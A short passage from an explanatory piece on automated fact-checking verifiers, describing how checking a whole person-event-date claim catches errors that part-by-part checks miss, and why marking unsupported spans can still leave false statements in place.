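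The remaining remedy is to check the whole pairing after checking its parts. The verifier receives the person, event and date in one claim, and returns "supported" only if the reference links all three. The link may span several sentences, such as one that gives the year and another that describes the lecture. If the reference contains the parts but doesn't link them, the verifier returns "not enough information". Without this check, it could accept the false date of Curie's chemistry prize or the Prague lecture because the reference supports their parts separately.

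The check can't distinguish the invented lecture from a real one that the reference omits. Treating both as false would repeat the mistake of verifiers that reject most true premises, so someone has to look further or decide what to print. Marking the unsupported part of a sentence, as TriQua does, lets an editor delete a doubtful date and keep the rest. That works for the chemistry prize, which Curie did win. Deleting the lecture's date would leave "Curie lectured in Prague", which is still false and even harder to refute.
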